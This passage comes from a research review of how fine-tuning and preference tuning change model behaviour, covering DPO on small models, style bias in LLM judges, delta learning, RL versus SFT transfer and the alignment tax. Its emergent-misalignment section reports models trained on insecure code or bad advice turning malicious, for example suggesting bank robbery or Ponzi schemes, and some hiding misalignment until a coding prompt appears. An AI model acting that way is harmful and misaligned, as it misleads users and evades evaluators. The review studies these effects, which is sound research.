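Their smallest model has the same number of parameters as llamalogue, and DPO failed on it altogether. Even the best version won only 16.3 per cent of chat comparisons with the model it started from. A different loss, which raises the probability of the replies as well as contrasting them, brought this to 68.1 per cent on the same data. Small models can evidently learn general chat preferences, but whether they do can depend on the loss and training settings. A single failed run with a small model is therefore weak evidence against a kind of feedback.

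### What does a chat preference score measure?

A rise in chat preference scores may also reflect a change in style more than better answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model acts as judge and compares a chatbot's answers with those of the same baseline model each time. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the style score correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

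These correlations don't prove that style drives the overall score, because a judge that scores an answer highly overall may also rate everything else about it highly. The team therefore altered the best-performing model's answers and had the judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the overall score by only 13 per cent. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63 per cent, and making their tone obnoxious and sarcastic lowered it by 96 per cent. Each answer still contained other, correct information, but a judge that scored mainly on accuracy would surely have marked answers down more for a major error than for brevity.

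Training that improves style can therefore produce a large gain on such a test while knowledge stays the same. That gain would match the training goal, as in the storytelling study, where the best story appealed directly to the teacher that rated it. This effect would not explain all the results from larger models, because a program can check instruction following without a judge, and people in the study by Wu and colleagues also preferred the DPO answers for two of the three models.

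Comparisons between finished models show a related gap. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with fixed answers. Arena-Hard had a correlation of only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. Chatbot Arena, where people vote, had higher correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used reward models trained on human or GPT-4 preferences to rank 4,576 models by helpfulness or honesty, then compared these rankings with the models' average benchmark scores. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlations were only 0.04 to 0.20. They were somewhat higher, up to 0.37, for models with at least 30 billion parameters. Large models probably differ less in overall ability, which would make any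 correlation harder to see. The rankings also depend on which responses the reward models score highly, so they are only a proxy for human votes.

Gutierrez and colleagues then weighted each benchmark question to reproduce the preference rankings of smaller models. For the models with at least 70 billion parameters, which were not used to set the weights, the correlations rose to between 0.33 and 0.71. The benchmarks therefore contained information about preferences that the plain average had hidden. Similarly, a flat MMLU average after tuning may hide gains on some questions that cancel losses on others.

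## When does narrow fine-tuning change behaviour widely?

Tuning a chat model on volunteers' votes made it much less safe, so training can change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In other experiments, even narrower training material changed behaviour more widely. An explanation of why dialogue tuning leaves grammar scores flat also has to account for these cases.

### Insecure code and bad advice

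In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, with replies containing security flaws. The fine-tuning was supervised, so there were no rejected replies.

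The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code presented as educational, and neither produced this misalignment. The second control suggests that the flawed code alone was not the cause, and that it mattered what kind of assistant would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

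Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned in many of the subjects when the team used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is one number per answer, as in the studies of caregiver feedback, so a signal that carries little information can still have wide effects.

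### Strengthening a trait the model already has

The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. If the fine-tuning data contains bad advice about cars, writing more like a malicious character makes that advice more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens this tendency. Such a character would give bad advice on other subjects too, so the model's answers on those subjects also change.

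To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Narrow training also reversed the misalignment broadly. After 35 small training steps on correct health advice, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5 per cent of the time.

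*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the misalignment rate in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

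In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such trend. Rewriting the training data in another format, for example turning medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. The researchers reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona.

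These results are evidence against a complete change of character. They are consistent with a weaker version of the explanation, in which training strengthens an existing tendency most in contexts that resemble the training data.

### How reliably does misalignment spread?

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. But such a large size isn't strictly required, because *Re-Emergent Misalignment* lists a 32-billion-parameter coding model among the most affected in the original study. Training on bad advice also seems to cause broad misalignment more easily than training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27 to 35 per cent on unrelated prompts after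 training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

Misalignment appeared only after the affected models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding task, so a shorter run would have seemed to change only their coding. Too little training is unlikely to explain the flat grammar scores in the dialogue study, where DPO training made ten passes through the data.

Standard tests can also miss a wider change in behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat data. The models looked aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. They did so more often when the training data contained more insecure code.

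### Learning from two weak models

Emergent misalignment mostly makes models worse, but Geng, Ivison and colleagues report a broad improvement from preference data in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. They used DPO to tune Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a supervised model with 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen response, and its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling wrote the rejected one.

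| Test | Before | After DPO | The 3B model that wrote the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| PopQA (facts) | 29.6 | 31.7 | 15.7 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 83.4 | 77.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 12.2 | 36.1 | 17.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 64.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 57.2 |
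| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 63.4 | 57.5 |

The average rose by 6.2 points, slightly more than with the official Tülu 3 preference data (average 63.0), which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge. But AlpacaEval 2, MATH and TruthfulQA account for more than two thirds of the total gain, and four of the 11 scores changed by less than two points.

Imitating weak responses has a different effect from learning preferences between them. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses from weaker models, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it to 64.5.

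They prove a simplified version of the hypothesis for a model that sorts points into two classes. Let *s*, *c* and *r* measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher each agree with a perfect model, where 1 is full agreement. The useful part of the training signal is

(*c* − *r*) × (1 − *s*²)

With *s* = 0.8, *c* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.4, this is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves if this value outweighs the part of the teachers' errors that reinforces the student's own, as it usually does when the model has many dimensions.

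Another experiment used preference pairs that differed only in the number of bold headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. After DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed (6.1), as expected from the cancellation argument for a property that doesn't differ within pairs.

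The paired responses from the two Qwen models differed in many ways at once, because larger models tend to be more accurate, follow instructions better and write more clearly. The prompts were also diverse, taken from the 271,000 in the Tülu 3 recipe. The experiment therefore shows that preference tuning can improve more than the test that matches its training goal, but not that narrow data can have wide effects.

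A difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses doesn't always help. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, tuning lowered the student model's average score. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO made good responses less likely, because even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own.

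### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers transfer to changed rules. In one task, a card game, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while SFT lowered it to 3.4 per cent. In a navigation task tested with new names for the directions, RL raised the accuracy of each step from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while SFT lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

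"Generalizes" here means handling a variant of the same task. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced SFT's failure in the card game to the fixed instructions used in training. The rule never changed, so the model learned to ignore it. When the team varied the rule in training, SFT models handled unseen values well.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training only on mathematics affects performance in other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base either by SFT on a larger model's worked solutions or by RL with a reward for correct answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same base model and training problems.

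| Test | Huan: before | Huan: SFT | Huan: RL | Cheng: before | Cheng: SFT | Cheng: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| HEAD-QA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
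| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 |

Both teams found that RL on mathematics improved programming and science, and that SFT damaged instruction following far more than RL did, though RL also lowered it in the second study. The smaller damage from RL fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that RL keeps a model closer to its starting point. But when Cheng and colleagues trained another model, Gemma 3 12B, on the same problems, its planning and science scores fell slightly.

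Some of the apparent transfer probably comes from how the models present their answers. The two teams' planning scores for the same untrained model differ by almost 44 points, so the test set-up must have a large effect. With the higher starting score, RL's gain shrinks from 55 points to 12. Similarly, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro before training, 45.7 after RL on mathematics and 1.1 after one version of SFT. Guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would score about 10 per cent, so a model that scores 1.1 must often fail to give an answer that the scoring program can read. Much of RL's gain may come from fixing that problem.

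Two studies from 2026 also challenge the claim that SFT cannot generalise. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same weak transfer after one pass through 20,000 worked solutions. When they made eight passes, scores on many other tests fell at first and then rose above their starting level. By the end, Qwen3-14B's programming score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent, and its MMLU-Pro score from 61.8 to 74.4. Even training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game improved results in programming and science. Weaker models gained little and mostly produced longer answers. The training also made models less resistant to harmful requests.

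Hou and colleagues point out that RL usually trains on several attempts at each problem, whereas SFT often uses one solution. When they ran SFT on as many attempts as RL, including the wrong ones, it generalised about as well as RL. SFT on a mixture of sources did even better, but 90 per cent of the mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so part of that success came from RL.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the one for emergent misalignment. In their theory, RL favours strategies that the model already uses and that work on the training problems. It helps on other tasks where the same strategies work, and hurts where they replace better ones. They found that the number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from 16 earlier attempts at the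 same question. Those strategies may have been rare before training, or new.

### The alignment tax

Preference tuning can lower a model's scores on general tests, an effect known as the alignment tax. In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described InstructGPT's losses on public language tests as minimal.

Recent estimates of the loss in general abilities mostly range from zero to about 5 points for models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Selective DPO, a DPO variant, on people's preferences for helpful or harmless answers. In three settings, the average score across knowledge, instruction following, science, coding and mathematics fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points, while the alignment score rose by 3.4 to 10.5. *MAPES* (2026), which tuned models for several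 values at once, found no large loss on two academic tests, but cautions that two tests can't show that reasoning in general is intact.

Larger losses can come from a failed run or a faulty measurement. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods on Llama 3.2 3B. Five changed its average score by less than 0.3 from a starting value of 6.33, but ORPO cut it to 2.12. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a scoring program that accepted only strictly matching answers made a model's abilities appear to collapse. More careful scoring showed a real but gradual loss that affected some tasks more than others.

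### Three questions about each case

These results are easier to sort by asking whether the better and worse data differed in a broad trait, whether the model already had that trait, and whether the test measured behaviour or stored knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning has no worse response, so its training responses are compared with what the model would normally have written.

| Training | Broad difference in the data? | Trait already in the model? | What the tests asked for | Result |
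|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real replies over random ones (llamalogue) | No, mainly fit with the remark | Partly | Sentence rankings and knowledge | Flat |
| Insecure code or bad advice | Yes, harmfulness | Apparently | Behaviour | Wide change in some models |
| Larger model's responses over a smaller one's | Yes, general quality | Yes | Both | Large gains in chat and mathematics, small ones in knowledge |
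| Rewards for correct mathematics | Yes, sound reasoning | Largely | Both | Gains and losses |
| Teacher's rewrites over a small student's text (BabyLM) | Yes, general quality | Only weakly | Sentence rankings and knowledge | No clear gain |

The answers to the first two questions would explain why preferring a larger model's responses helped Tülu but a similar contrast did little for the BabyLM students. Tülu could already reason and follow instructions, so DPO could strengthen those abilities, while the students had far less ability to build on. But Tülu is also about 60 times as large as the biggest student and saw much more varied prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trait.

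The second question is also hard to answer before training. If the only evidence that a model has a trait is that the trait later spreads, the explanation is circular. The toxic persona feature partly avoids this problem because researchers can find and strengthen it in the original model. Li and colleagues can also predict which prompts will be most affected. But nobody has identified a feature like the toxic persona one for grammar or conversational skill in the BabyLM models.

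The third question separates knowledge from behaviour too sharply. Tülu's PopQA score rose by 2.1 points even though the model that wrote the chosen responses had stored far fewer of the facts. DPO is very unlikely to have taught Tülu those facts, so it probably made Tülu better at using facts it had already stored. A change in behaviour can therefore affect the score on a test of stored knowledge. The gain on ARC-Challenge after tuning on social questions is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether those pairs strengthened a broad trait or just gave the model practice at multiple choice.

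Grammar tests such as BLiMP fit neither category, since the model only ranks sentences that someone else wrote. Narrow training can still affect such rankings. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compared the probabilities of fixed harmful and harmless answers before and after training. In nine of ten held-out pairs, all three models shifted towards the harmful answer, even though the model trained on medical advice had written all the answers. The test used only ten pairs, and the shift may not have changed which answer was more probable, but it suggests that a strong enough trait can affect how a model ranks text as well as what it writes.

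No experiment has yet varied all three factors in the same model. The dialogue study and the cases of wide change differ in model size, training method and data as well as in the breadth of the trait, so any of these could have caused the different results.
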